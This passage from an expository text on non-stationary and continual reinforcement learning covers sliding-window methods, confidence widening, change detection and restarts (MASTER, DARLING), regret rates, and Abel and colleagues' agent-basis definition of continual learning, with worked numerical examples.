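4. **Act.** It follows the policy until the step number is a multiple of $W$, or until its visits to some state-action pair in this interval match the number in the window before it.

Optimism makes the agent explore. If a favourable guess is right, the agent earns a high reward; otherwise it collects data that correct the guess. The stopping rule makes the agent replan at least every $W$ steps but usually leaves it enough time to gather useful data.

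The confidence sets need a lot of data to be informative. In the two-state example with $T$ = 1,000,000 and an allowed failure probability of 5%, the confidence set for a state-action pair's reward still includes every value between 0 and 1 after 100 visits. After 10,000 visits, it includes only values within about 0.12 of the estimate.

### How mixed data can make a state look hard to reach

Using only recent data works well in bandit problems, where the agent does not have to travel between states. In an MDP, Cheung and colleagues found that it can fail even when the budget is small. Their example has two rooms (the states) with two buttons (the actions) in each. At any moment, one button in each room moves the agent to the other room, while the other button does nothing. Every 100 steps, the buttons swap roles. The agent can always change rooms in one step, so the true diameter is always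 1.

Now suppose the agent's choices happen to follow this pattern:

| Steps | Room | Button pressed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Left | 1 | Nothing happens |
| 101 | Left | 1 | The roles have swapped, so the agent moves right |
| 102–200 | Right | 2 | Nothing happens |
| 201–300 | Right | 1 | The roles have swapped back, so nothing happens |
| 301 | Right | 1 | The roles have swapped again, so the agent moves left |
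| 302–400 | Left | 2 | Nothing happens |

In each room, button 1 worked once in 101 attempts and button 2 never worked. In a model built from these 400 steps, changing rooms therefore takes 101 steps on average. Every observation is accurate, but the agent almost always pressed each button while that button was inactive. If the agent had pressed both buttons equally often under both sets of rules, each would have seemed to work half the time, and the estimated diameter would have been 2.

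This undermines the regret proof. In optimistic planning, the regret caused by an error in the transition probabilities depends on the span of the bias in the chosen model. The span stays small if the confidence sets contain at least one model with a small diameter. In this example, even allowing for statistical error, every model in the sets has a diameter of at least order $\sqrt{W/\log W}$, so a longer window makes the problem worse.

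Cheung and colleagues fix this with *confidence widening*, which adds a constant $\eta$ to the allowed error in the transition probabilities. With $\eta = 0.2$, the planner can shift a probability of 0.1 from "nothing happens" to "the door opens". It can then use a model in which any button opens the door at least one time in ten, which reduces the diameter to 10 or less.

The proof considers two cases. If the current rules lie within the widened sets, those sets contain a model with diameter at most $D_{\max}$, so planning works. The extra optimism then increases regret by at most about $D_{\max}\eta$ per step. If the current rules lie outside the widened sets, they must have changed by more than $\eta$ within the window, which uses up part of the budget. This can happen in only about $B_p/\eta$ windows, so even if the agent receives no reward in them, it loses at most about $WB_p/\eta$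 in total.

### How long the window should be

A longer window contains more data, but also more outdated data. With only one state, the agent does not need to move between states, and widening is unnecessary. If we ignore constants and the size of the environment, outdated data then add about $BW$ to the regret over the run, where $B = B_r + B_p$ is the total budget, and statistical error adds about $T/\sqrt{W}$. The two terms are equal when $W = (T/B)^{2/3}$, which gives a regret of about $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

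With several states, widening by $\eta$ adds two terms to the regret, $BW/\eta$ and $T\eta$. The best choice is $\eta = \sqrt{BW/T}$, which makes both terms $\sqrt{BWT}$. They match the statistical error when $W = \sqrt{T/B}$, and the regret becomes $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. For $T$ of a million steps and a budget $B$ of 10, the added terms reduce the best window $W$ from about 2,150 steps to 316 and raise the regret per step from about 0.02 to 0.06.

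The same trade-off appears in systems with continuous states. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies episodic tasks and bounds the error of a learned model by the sum of two terms. The first is statistical uncertainty, which the model can estimate. The second grows with the drift since the oldest data in use, and the model's uncertainty estimate does not include it. A model fitted to all past data can therefore be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is very low. In one experiment, the maximum force available to move a simulated pendulum suddenly declined. An agent that kept all its data failed to adapt, while agents that used a sliding window or periodically deleted their data recovered.

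Choosing $W$ and $\eta$ this way requires knowing the budget. When the budget is unknown, Cheung and colleagues divide the run into blocks and use a bandit algorithm to choose the settings for each block based on the rewards from earlier blocks. The state at the start of a block depends on the agent's earlier actions, so they use a bandit algorithm that works even when its past choices affect later rewards. The regret bound has the same order as when the budget is known.

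### Testing for change and restarting

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) proposes MASTER, a more general method that doesn't need the budget either. It runs copies of a standard optimistic learner on several time scales and restarts when the results are inconsistent with fixed rules. The learner must supply an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward. Under fixed rules, this estimate is at least as high as the true optimum, and the average reward approaches the estimate at a known rate.

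A change can break this pattern by worsening the current policy, so that rewards fall below the estimate, or by improving a policy the learner had abandoned, as when the closed path reopens. To detect the second kind of change, the method starts fresh copies that explore again.

It works in blocks whose lengths double. In a block of 1,024 steps, it schedules one copy of the learner for the whole block. For a typical learner, it also starts a new copy in each of the four 256-step intervals with probability $1/2$, in each of the sixteen 64-step intervals with probability $1/4$, and so on. When several copies overlap, the one with the shortest schedule acts and learns while the others pause. Short copies can detect large changes quickly, and long ones can detect small changes, which take more data.

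The agent applies two tests:

- When a copy finishes, did its average reward exceed the lowest optimistic estimate in the block by more than chance would explain? If so, something has improved.
- Has the average reward in the block fallen too far below the optimistic estimates? If so, something has become worse.

If either test detects a change, the agent discards what it has learned and starts again with short blocks. For episodic problems, Wei and Luo give a regret bound that is the smaller of $\sqrt{LT}$ and $B^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}$, where $L$ is the number of stretches with fixed rules and $T$ now counts episodes. The first is much smaller when changes are large but rare. With a million episodes, the first is about 3,200 for ten stretches, and the second is about 22,500 for a budget of $B = 10$.

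### What the method needs without episodes

Without episodes, the agent sees reward one step at a time and never gets a complete trial of a policy. A paused copy may also resume in a different state from where it stopped. Wei and Luo show that this mismatch reduces reward only slightly, because interruptions are infrequent and the agent can return to the earlier state in a communicating MDP.

Mixed data again make confidence widening necessary, but Wei and Luo's algorithm adjusts the amount of widening, $\eta$, as it runs. The planner starts with a tiny $\eta$ and doubles it until the span of the bias in its model is at most twice the assumed diameter. It also keeps a running total of the widening, and the agent restarts if this total becomes too large, because the transition dynamics have then probably changed a lot.

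The tests now depend on the diameter, which the agent may not know. If it knows the largest diameter, the regret bound has the same order as in the episodic setting. If it knows only $L$ or $B$, it can start with a small guess for the diameter and double it whenever there are more restarts than the known amount of change could explain. If it knows none of these, Wei and Luo tune with a bandit algorithm, which adds a term of order $T^{3/4}$. They leave open whether such an agent can avoid the extra term.

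### Problems with the tests and the proof

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, found that the tests are too cautious to be useful in practice. In the settings they analysed, which exclude the version without episodes, neither test can detect a change in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion rounds. For a bandit with two options, the minimum is 143 billion. In shorter runs, the method only restarts copies at random. The regret bound exceeds the total possible reward until about $4 \times 10^{14}$ rounds.

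The same researchers later reported a more basic problem in the regret proof (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026, *DARLING*). They say one step conditions on an event that affects the random schedule of copies but still uses the probabilities from before the conditioning, and that, to their knowledge, the error cannot be fixed. If they are right, the regret bounds are unproven, though not necessarily false. The version without episodes relies on the same kind of schedule, so its bounds are in doubt too.

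DARLING, their alternative for episodic tasks, detects changes more directly. At regular intervals, the agent spends an episode acting at random and uses the data only to detect changes. It keeps a separate record of rewards and next states for each combination of state, action and step in the episode, and restarts its learner if any record's average shifts. This can reveal a reopened path even if the learner never chooses "go". With $N$ changes over $T$ episodes, the regret grows as $\sqrt{NT}$, which matches a lower bound they prove. But the changes must be far enough apart to detect, and random actions must reach the places where changes can occur.

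### Restarting policies and keeping old knowledge

The methods so far plan with a model or learn values. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (Jali, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that instead adjusts its policy directly to raise its average return. One part of the agent estimates the gain and each action's value, much as in R-learning, and another makes high-value actions more likely. Higher learning rates help the agent forget old rules but make its estimates noisier. At fixed intervals, the agent also resets its policy to uniformly random so that it tries neglected actions again. For a million steps and a budget of 10, the paper's formula gives about 68 restarts.

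Jali and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $B^{1/6}T^{5/6}$. The order is the same when the budget is unknown and a bandit algorithm has to tune the settings. The proof assumes that the agent's visits to states quickly settle into a stable pattern under every policy and every set of rules, and that no policy neglects states that an optimal policy would use. The two-state example again does not satisfy these assumptions. Their algorithm also draws a new random state at each restart, so it isn't strictly reset-free.

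Restarting from scratch wastes knowledge that is still correct. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, address this in an episodic algorithm called RestartQ-UCB, which erases its Q-values on a fixed schedule and replaces them with the highest possible ones. They test three changes:

- *Partial restarts* raise each Q-value only as far as the budget says the true value could have risen.
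- *Adaptive restarts* occur only when the agent expects to earn more by relearning than by continuing. Suppose it earns 60 per period, used to earn 100, and would earn 30 while relearning. With ten periods left, restarting gives $30 + 9 \times 100 = 930$ instead of 600, but with one period left it gives 30 instead of 60.
- *Selective restarts* change only the Q-values along the paths that led to a surprising result.

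Partial and adaptive restarts together reduced dynamic regret by 74% in randomly generated environments. Selective restarts, with a different learner, reduced it by 91% in a combination-lock problem with sudden changes. Nonaka and colleagues proved no new regret rate and tested only these two kinds of environment. Partial restarts also require the budget, and adaptive restarts cannot detect a change that doesn't affect the agent's current reward, such as the path reopening.

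### The rates compared

The table leaves out logarithms and all factors other than time and the amount of change. $T$ is the number of steps for RestartQ-UCB and the methods without episodes, and the number of episodes for all other methods.

| Method | Episodes? | Must know the budget? | Regret rate | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues, sliding window | no | yes | $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | Bounded diameters |
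| The same, tuned by a bandit algorithm | no | no | $(B+1)^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | Bounded diameters |
| Wei and Luo | yes | no | $\min\{\sqrt{LT},\ B^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt{T}\}$ | Proof disputed |
| The same, known largest diameter | no | no | As above | Proof disputed |
| The same, nothing known | no | no | As above, plus $T^{3/4}$ | Proof disputed |
| Jali and colleagues | no, but redraws the state at restarts | no | $B^{1/6}T^{5/6}$ | All policies settle quickly |
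| RestartQ-UCB | yes | yes | $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | Small tables |
| Nonaka and colleagues | yes | for partial restarts | None proved | Two test environments |
| Gerogiannis and colleagues, DARLING | yes | no | $\sqrt{NT}$ | Detectable, well-separated changes |

For a given variation budget, no algorithm can guarantee a better regret rate than $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ in the worst case. But an algorithm with a better guaranteed rate does not necessarily perform better on a particular problem. In simulations on a small artificial MDP, Jali and colleagues' method performed about as well as the sliding-window algorithm, although the method's regret bound is weaker. Jali and colleagues suspect that their analysis is too loose.

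The bounds can also be too large to be informative for runs of a realistic length. With 10 states, 2 actions, a diameter of 10 and a budget of 10, Cheung and colleagues' full bound exceeds the total possible reward until about 200 million steps, even without constants and logarithms. Most of these results assume either a table with an entry for every state-action pair, or rewards and transitions that are linear in known features. Iten and colleagues' theory covers smooth nonlinear systems, but they had to modify their algorithms to use neural networks. None of the bounds shows that a large neural network will adapt well to changing rules.

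### When change never slows down

In every rate in the table that depends on $B$, the exponents of $B$ and $T$ in the main term add up to 1, so the bound on the loss per step depends only on the average change per step, $B/T$. If the environment changes at a steady rate, the budget $B$ grows in proportion to $T$ and this bound never shrinks. The guarantee in *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) likewise requires the total variation to grow more slowly than $T$.

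A better algorithm can't remove this limit in general. When the path opens or closes at random with probability 0.001 per step, the agent always needs some time to notice each change, so its regret grows in proportion to time. It can still perform well, however. The agent that tested the path every 63 steps came within 0.02 reward per step of one that could see the regime.

For the average loss to shrink towards zero, gradual change must die away and sudden changes must become further apart, as Gerogiannis and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper. Even then, the agent may need to keep learning forever. Suppose the success probability of "go" switches between 1 and 0.1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After $T$ steps, there have been about $\sqrt{T}$ changes, so the budget grows more slowly than time and Cheung and colleagues' bound on the loss per step approaches zero. But the changes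 continue indefinitely, so an agent that doesn't know the schedule can never safely stop checking for them.

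## What it means for the best agent never to stop learning

An agent that keeps testing the closed path may or may not count as still learning, depending on which fixed behaviours we compare it with. A definition of continual learning has to make that comparison precise.

### Ring's account

The idea of continual reinforcement learning goes back to Ring's (1994) doctoral dissertation, *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments*, which described continual learning as the constant development of complex behaviours "with no final end in mind". Later skills build on earlier ones, so the agent should learn hierarchically. Ring built an agent called CHILD to do this. Its learning algorithm mastered standard sequence tasks more than 100 times faster than competing neural networks, and CHILD could transfer its skills to similar but harder tasks, which it then learned faster still.

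Ring (2005) later gave the idea a mathematical form in a workshop paper, *Toward a Formal Framework for Continual Learning*, which dropped the assumption that the world has recurring states. The agent has only its history of observations, rewards and actions. For any policy, that history gives a probability distribution over possible futures, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected future return. It keeps refitting a model to its history, predicting rewards from the model and adjusting its policy. The model may change at any moment, and the agent's short-term aims may change with it. In a structured world, however, each new model shares components with the previous one, so old knowledge remains useful.

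Ring presents this framework as a superset of classical reinforcement learning, since the environment may turn out to be an ordinary MDP. The framework therefore can't separate continual problems from other problems. An agent in the two-state example could refit its model forever, even though "always go" would remain the best policy. Abel and colleagues keep Ring's very general environments and add a criterion for whether learning ever ends.

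### Environments and agents as functions of history

A *history* $h$ is the full sequence of actions and observations so far, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all finite histories. With $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of actions and $\mathcal{O}$ for the set of observations, the two sides of the interaction are

$$e : \mathcal{H} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O}), \qquad \lambda : \mathcal{H} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A}).$$

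The environment $e$ takes a history and an action and gives a probability for each possible next observation. The agent $\lambda$ takes a history and gives a probability for each possible action. The symbol $\Delta$ stands for the set of probability distributions over the set written after it.

In the two-state example, we can let each observation contain the new state and the reward. A history might then begin with "go" and the observation (B, 0), followed by the only action in B and the observation (A, 3). The probability of each observation can depend on the whole history, including its length. The formalism therefore covers ordinary MDPs, hidden regimes and Khetarpal and colleagues' time-dependent environments, with or without episodes.

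The function $\lambda$ includes the learning algorithm. Q-learning with particular settings is one such function, because the history determines its table of estimates, which determines its next action probabilities. Formally, an agent is therefore a policy that may use the entire history. This definition obscures the fact that a Q-learner learns and a thermostat that always switches on at 19 degrees does not, because both are functions that stay fixed from the first step to the last.

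The *performance* $v(\lambda, e)$ is a bounded number that summarizes the rewards the agent can expect. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem consists of an environment, a performance measure and a set $\Lambda$ of available agents. The best agents are those with the highest performance:

$$\Lambda^* = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} v(\lambda, e).$$

### Learning as a search among fixed behaviours

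Abel and colleagues recover the idea of learning by comparing an agent with a set of simpler ones. An *agent basis* $\Lambda_B$ is any non-empty set of agents, and a *learning rule* $\sigma$ picks one of these base agents for each history. The basis *generates* an agent $\lambda$ if some learning rule reproduces its behaviour:

$$\lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h) \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ that can occur.}$$

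On the right, $\sigma(h)$ is the base agent that the rule picks after history $h$, and $\sigma(h)(h)$ is what that base agent does after the same history. For a neural network, the basis could be all possible settings of its weights, and the learning rule could be the training algorithm.

An agent *reaches* the basis if its search can end. This means that after at least one possible history $h$, it behaves like a single base agent $\lambda_B$ forever, whatever happens next:

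$$\exists h \;\; \exists \lambda_B \in \Lambda_B \;\; \forall h' : \quad \lambda(hh') = \lambda_B(hh').$$

Here $hh'$ is the history $h$ followed by a possible continuation $h'$. If no such $h$ exists, the agent *never reaches* the basis. Never reaching the basis is a strict requirement, because an agent that settles only after a one-in-a-million sequence of events still counts as reaching it.

The criterion concerns behaviour, so an agent can stop learning in this sense while its value estimates keep changing. One example is a Q-learner in the two-state environment with $\gamma = 0.9$, a constant learning rate and a fixed rate of random exploration. The true values in A are 14.21 for "go" and 13.79 for "take". The environment is deterministic, so the largest error in the estimates never grows. Once every estimate is within 0.2 of its true value, "go" will always have the higher estimate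 in A, and the agent has settled on one stationary policy, even though its estimates may go on changing by ever smaller amounts.

Abel and colleagues prove that every agent, in every environment, is generated by infinitely many bases that don't contain it. The proof is short:

1. Number all the histories that can occur when the agent acts in the environment.
2. Define one base agent that copies the original on even-numbered histories and does something different on odd-numbered ones. Define another that does the reverse.
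3. Neither is the original agent, but a learning rule that picks the one that copies it after each history reproduces it exactly.
4. Repeat with three base agents that each copy a third of the histories, then four, and so on.

The theorem guarantees that every agent can be described as searching, including a thermostat that never changes its setting. Abel and colleagues mean "searching" only in an "as if" sense, so the theorem does not imply that every agent really learns.

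### Continual agents and continual problems

An agent is a *continual learning agent* relative to a basis if the basis generates it and it never reaches the basis. A problem is a *continual reinforcement learning problem* if every best agent is a continual learning agent relative to the basis. The basis must be a proper subset of the available agents and must generate all of them.

A base agent trivially reaches the basis, since it is already one of the agents in it. The best agents in a continual problem never reach the basis, so a problem isn't continual if any base agent is among the best.

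Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with a grid world whose walls and rewarding locations change. The environment switches among ten MDPs with a probability of 0.001 per step, and the agent sees its position but not which MDP is active. They compared two Q-learners that both acted at random 15% of the time. One kept its learning rate at 0.1, while the other reduced its learning rate to zero and so stopped learning. Over 250 runs, the learner with the constant rate earned a higher average reward.

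Abel and colleagues call this result unsurprising. It shows that one algorithm beats another, but whether the problem is continual depends on the best possible agents, and neither algorithm is necessarily one of them. An agent that recognized a returning MDP and reused its old policy could do better than both. The claim that the problem is continual rests instead on the argument that each MDP has a different optimal policy, so a policy that is optimal now will stop being optimal after the next switch.

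That argument also holds only if the switches are slow enough for an agent to follow. If a fair coin flip at every step determined whether the path from A to B was open, the past would not help an agent predict the next attempt, as with the coin-flip option in Liu and colleagues' example. No agent could average more than 1 per step, so an agent could settle on "always take" without lowering its average reward.

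When the path changes with a probability of only 0.001 per step, the verdict is different. The definitions apply as follows:

| Symbol | In words | Path that opens and closes |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ | What the agent has done and observed | All trips so far and their results |
| $e$ | The environment | The two states and the hidden regime |
| $\lambda$ | An agent | Test a closed path every 63 steps |
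| $v$ | The performance measure | Average return |
| $\Lambda$ | The available agents | All agents, with any use of memory |
| $\Lambda_B$ | The agent basis | Stationary policies, which go from A with a fixed probability |
| $\sigma$ | The learning rule | "Always go" after a success, "always take" after a failure, and "always go" again when a test is due |
| $\Lambda^*$ | The best agents | Those with the highest average return |

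The best stationary policy earns 1 per step, and the testing agent earns about 1.23. If one of the best agents settled on a stationary policy after some possible history, it would earn at most 1 per step from then on, when it could have earned at least 1.23 by testing. Since that history has positive probability, the agent's expected average would be below the maximum, so it would not be one of the best. Every best agent therefore keeps switching, and the problem is continual relative to this basis.

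### Why an endless run is not enough

In the original two-state example, where the path is always open, the stationary policy "always go" has the highest possible average return, so an agent can adopt it and never change. The same applies to any fixed, fully observed MDP with finitely many states and actions, because some stationary policy is optimal for both the discounted and the average return. If the basis contains all stationary policies, such a problem is not continual, even if the run never ends.

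The main difference is that an infinite-horizon problem has an objective with no last reward, while a problem is continual if no single base agent can do as well as the best agents that keep switching between base agents.

A continual problem still requires endless interaction. If only the first $T$ rewards count, an agent can act perfectly until step $T$ and then settle on any base agent without losing any reward that counts. The thermostat in the hall with a demolition date therefore does not have a continual problem by the strict definition, even if builders alter the hall every week. But an endless series of short episodes can be a continual problem. For example, the agent might play four-step episodes of the two-state example forever while the path opens and closes between episodes.

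No real agent runs forever, so the strict definition is an idealization. Abel and colleagues mention variants that consider only finite histories, require the agent to settle with high probability, or count an agent as settled once it is sufficiently similar to a base agent. Behdin and colleagues favour the last kind of variant for deployed systems, where a range of performance is acceptable.

### How the performance measure affects the answer

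$v$ can be either the discounted return or the average return, so both are compatible with continual learning. The choice determines how much an agent loses if it stops learning.

With discounting from the first step, rewards after step $n$ carry a fraction $\gamma^n$ of the total weight. Suppose $\gamma = 0.999$ and an agent tests the path for 10,000 steps, then always takes it. The agent loses about 0.23 per step from then on, but those steps carry only 0.0045% of the weight, so the total discounted loss is about 0.01 out of a return of roughly 1,200. The agent is not quite optimal, so the problem is still continual by the strict definition, but such a small loss gives little reason to keep the agent learning. Under the average return, the same agent loses the full 0.23. The average return has the opposite weakness because it ignores any finite delay before the agent starts learning.

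Ring's formulation avoids this problem by discounting from the present moment instead of from the start of the agent's life. Bowling and Elelimy's proposed measure does the same, restarting the discounting at every step and weighting each starting point equally.

Whether the best agent ever stops learning can depend on the performance measure. Suppose a coin toss before the first step permanently sets the probability that "go" succeeds to either 0.4 or 0.6. Always choosing "go" would earn 0.86 per step at 0.4 and 1.125 at 0.6, so the agent should choose "take" at 0.4 and "go" at 0.6. The agent cannot be certain which probability applies after any finite number of attempts.

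- *Average return.* An agent that settles on any stationary policy has some chance of being wrong forever, which lowers its expected average. An agent that keeps testing, but more and more rarely, eventually finds the truth, and the tests cost nothing in the long run. Every best agent must therefore keep learning.
- *Discounted return with $\gamma = 0.9$.* Once the agent thinks the probability of the 0.6 case is below about a third, one more attempt costs more than the information could be worth. "Take" teaches it nothing new, so it takes forever.

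So a problem whose rules never change can be continual under the average return. This is consistent with the result for fully observed MDPs, because the success probability is a hidden part of the state. Abel and colleagues define the best agent relative to one given environment $e$. If $e$ is a single known MDP, that agent can start with the optimal policy and never needs to learn. Uncertainty about the rules matters only if it is part of $e$, as with the coin toss here, or if the definition covers a set of environments, an extension they mention.

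The result depends on requiring exact optimality. If we accept a small loss per step, an agent can test until it is nearly certain and then stop, as Wang's algorithm does. In the example where the path keeps opening and closing, an agent that stops learning loses 0.23 per step, however long it has been learning. This is a much stronger reason to call the problem continual.

Which states the agent can reach also matters when using the average return. Bowling and Elelimy regard the usual reachability assumptions as unsuited to continual learning, because a real agent can never return to an earlier situation. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, argue that such assumptions neither imply nor rule out a continual problem. In one of their examples, there is a single state with two actions, and which action is better keeps alternating. The agent must therefore keep changing its action,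 even though it can always reach every state. In another, the agent starts in one of two states and can never leave it, while the rewards there keep changing. Both examples assume that the basis contains only fixed action choices, and not a policy that chooses actions according to the time.

### An extension to risk

Rojas and Lee mainly study agents that care about more than the expected reward. A cautious agent might maximize the *conditional value at risk*, the average of the worst fraction $\tau$ of its rewards. In the original two-state example, "always go" produces rewards of 0 and 3 equally often, so its worst half averages 0. "Always take" produces 1 every time. An agent with $\tau = 0.5$ therefore prefers "take", and its preference switches to "go" when $\tau$ rises above 0.75. If $\tau$ keeps crossing 0.75 as the agent's tolerance for risk changes, the agent has to keep changing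 its policy even though the path never changes.

Rojas and Lee propose two requirements for measuring risk in continual learning. The agent must be able to calculate the risk from a finite memory, and new observations must be able to affect its assessments and behaviour infinitely often. A measure of risk at one fixed date fails the second requirement because later observations cannot affect it. They therefore propose *ergodic risk measures*, which the agent can calculate from a finite stretch of recent experience. In a small test where the agent could stay in either of two states, it moved from one to the other as its risk tolerance fell. In another test, it kept finding the less risky state as the reward distributions changed.

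They also reject *nested* risk measures, which calculate today's risk from tomorrow's and so keep the agent's rankings consistent over time. They argue that this consistency prevents new observations from changing the rankings. The argument seems too strong, because ordinary expected value is also consistent in this way, yet an agent that maximizes it can change its mind whenever it learns something. Their ergodic measures may still be useful.

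### The verdict depends on the basis

The most serious objection to Abel and colleagues' definition is that the basis is a free choice. They prove that, apart from one special case, we can turn any continual problem into a non-continual one by adding the best agents to the basis. For the path that opens and closes, the results are:

| Agent basis | Best base agent earns | Best available agent earns | Continual? |
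|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary policies based on A or B | 1 | about 1.23 | yes |
| The same, plus the best testing rule | about 1.23 | about 1.23 | no |
| Stationary policies based on A or B and the regime, if the agent can see it | 1.25 | 1.25 | no |

The environment switches the same way in all three cases. The testing agent learns forever relative to the stationary policies, but not relative to a basis that contains its own testing rule.

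Always using the smallest possible basis doesn't avoid the problem, because Abel and colleagues show that there can be more than one. Consider four agents with two buttons. One always presses the left button, one always presses the right, and the other two alternate, starting on different buttons. The constant pair can generate all four agents, as can the alternating pair, but no single agent can, so both pairs are smallest possible bases. Whichever pair is used as the basis, the agents in the other pair never settle. If the basis is the alternating pair, an agent that presses the left button forever therefore counts as a continual learner.

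Abel and colleagues reply with a conjecture that any definition based on learning and convergence needs an arbitrarily chosen reference point. They also argue that the choice is constrained in practice, because an engineer who builds a neural network has already chosen a set of possible weights, limited by memory and computing power, and a training algorithm that searches it. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a small network with 32 units and 64 adjustable numbers. If its step size falls to zero, the network settles on one setting and stops learning. They contrast this with a method that keeps adjusting the step size, which never reaches zero. The nonzero step size is good evidence that the learning rule permits endless learning, although the weights could still stop changing if the errors that drive the updates vanished.

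The practical reply is convincing for a particular design, but then whether an environment requires continual learning depends partly on that design, so the claim is incomplete unless it names the basis. The basis must also exclude all the best agents. Abel and colleagues link this exclusion to limits on memory and computation, which are the subject of *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2025).

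Whether an agent has stopped learning also depends on whether we count its designers as part of it. Many companies deploy a fixed model and retrain it when its performance drops. Behdin and colleagues accept that this can be continual learning if the system itself decides when to retrain. If engineers decide, the agent is still learning only if we count them as part of it.

### No general test for whether an agent has stopped

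Abel and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, environment and basis, whether the agent reaches the basis. The proof uses the *halting problem*, the question of whether a computer program ever finishes, which no algorithm can answer for every program.

A general test for whether an agent reaches a basis would also solve the halting problem. Suppose the environment shows each step of a running program, and an agent reports "not yet" until the program finishes and "halted" from then on. If the basis contains only an agent that always reports "halted", the first agent reaches the basis if and only if the program finishes.

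The definition can still be useful. The proof needs environments that can run arbitrary programs, and Abel and colleagues expect the question to be answerable in some special cases. A short argument was enough for the path that opens and closes. A more practical difficulty is that observation alone can't answer the question, because an agent that has kept the same policy for a million steps may change it at the next one. We have to know how the agent works, and often how its environment works too.

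### Switching without improving

A continual learning agent doesn't have to get better at anything. Suppose an agent in the original two-state example alternates between "take" and "go" each time it is in A. It earns 1, 0 and 3 in every three steps, an average of 1.33 per step, while "always go" would earn 1.5. Because it never settles on a stationary policy, it is a continual learning agent relative to that basis. Yet it ignores everything it observes and never catches up with an agent that has settled on "always go".

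The definition of a continual problem partly addresses this objection because it requires the best agents to keep switching. The alternating agent is not one of the best, so its existence doesn't make the two-state example continual. Abel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a classification task in which the agent earns 1 for each correct label and loses 1 for each wrong one. The problem is not continual if one fixed classifier remains optimal as the data change, but it is if the correct labels change so much that only agents that keep switching classifiers are optimal.

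Even the best agents may not accumulate knowledge. In Rojas and Lee's example, where the better of two actions alternates on a schedule, an agent that knows the schedule from the start can follow it forever. Because it never settles on one action, it counts as learning under the definition, although most people would say it had nothing left to learn. Ring had a more ambitious idea, in which each skill is the foundation for the next. The definition captures learning without an end point, but not this growth.

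Meinert and colleagues treat Abel and colleagues' definition as the broad one and add practical conditions to it. Their list of ten desirable properties includes keeping useful abilities and transferring them to new objectives. They say that an agent could learn continually without having all ten, and that having all ten would not prove that it learns continually.

### Fixed weights and a growing memory

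The choice of basis matters in practice for language-model agents, such as a coding assistant whose weights never change but which saves notes after each task and reads them before the next.

Suppose the basis contains every possible setting of the weights, and each base agent can read and write notes. The assistant is then a base agent itself, so it has reached the basis before its first task. Suppose instead that all base agents have the same weights and each has a fixed set of notes. The assistant then switches from one base agent to another whenever it writes a note that changes its behaviour. If it does this forever, it is a continual learning agent.

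The basis of fixed notes is more useful to someone who can't retrain the model, because it distinguishes an assistant that uses its experience from one that doesn't. Behdin and colleagues allow that learning from context can in principle count as a continual learning rule, with the context as part of the agent's changing internal state. They consider it an open question whether a limited context window lets the agent explore well and work out which of its actions led to a reward.

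The size of an assistant's memory doesn't reliably show whether it is still learning. If its notes keep growing but no longer affect what it does, it has settled. An assistant with room for only one page could keep rewriting that page and never settle. Changes in behaviour also may not improve performance. For example, Froger and colleagues found that DeepSeek v4 Pro completed fewer tasks in one long session than in separate sessions.

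The assistant's *problem* is continual if no fixed set of notes would serve as well as notes that it keeps revising. This is probably true if its users keep changing the software in ways that it can't predict. One complete set of notes might be enough if the software never changes and the notes fit in the context window.

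## Agents smaller than their world, and how to judge them

A coding assistant whose notes don't fit in its context window may have to keep rewriting them even if the software never changes. Any agent that can't store everything useful about its environment likewise has to choose what to remember, and the best choice may change over time.

Kumar and colleagues base their account of continual learning on this limit. The agent's objective is to maximize average return with a fixed amount of computation per step. Limited computation also limits memory in practice. An agent with a fixed time to act can't reread a history that grows forever, and bigger networks take more computation to update, as bigger stores of past data do to search. The agent therefore keeps a bounded summary of its history and uses it to choose actions.

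### A worked example of tracking

One of their examples is an agent that predicts the next day's electricity price in a market with two seasons, each with its own fixed pricing rule. An agent with enough memory learns both rules and then has nothing left to learn. A smaller agent can store only one, so it has to relearn the current rule every time the season changes.

To put numbers on this, suppose the price averages 40 in summer and 80 in winter, each season lasts 180 days, and daily prices vary around the average with a standard deviation of 10. The agent doesn't know these averages and can store only one number, $U$, which is its prediction for tomorrow. When it sees a price $Y$, it makes the update

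$$U \leftarrow U + \alpha\,(Y - U),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero so that $U$ becomes the average of all past prices, the prediction settles at 60. It is then 20 away from the seasonal average every day, a squared error of 400.

With a constant $\alpha$, the prediction follows the seasons but has two sources of error. After each change of season, it starts 40 away from the new average, and this gap shrinks by a factor of $1-\alpha$ per day. Daily noise also keeps shifting the prediction.

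| Learning rate | Error from season changes | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks to 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 47 | 5 | 52 |
| 0.26 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 33 | 45 |
| 1 | 9 | 100 | 109 |

The totals leave out the random part of tomorrow's price, which no agent can predict. At the best learning rate, about 0.26, the agent that never settles has less than a tenth of the error of the agent that does. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) had already described a simple problem with fixed rules on which tracking beats every algorithm that converges. It also reported the same advantage in a program that learned to play Go.

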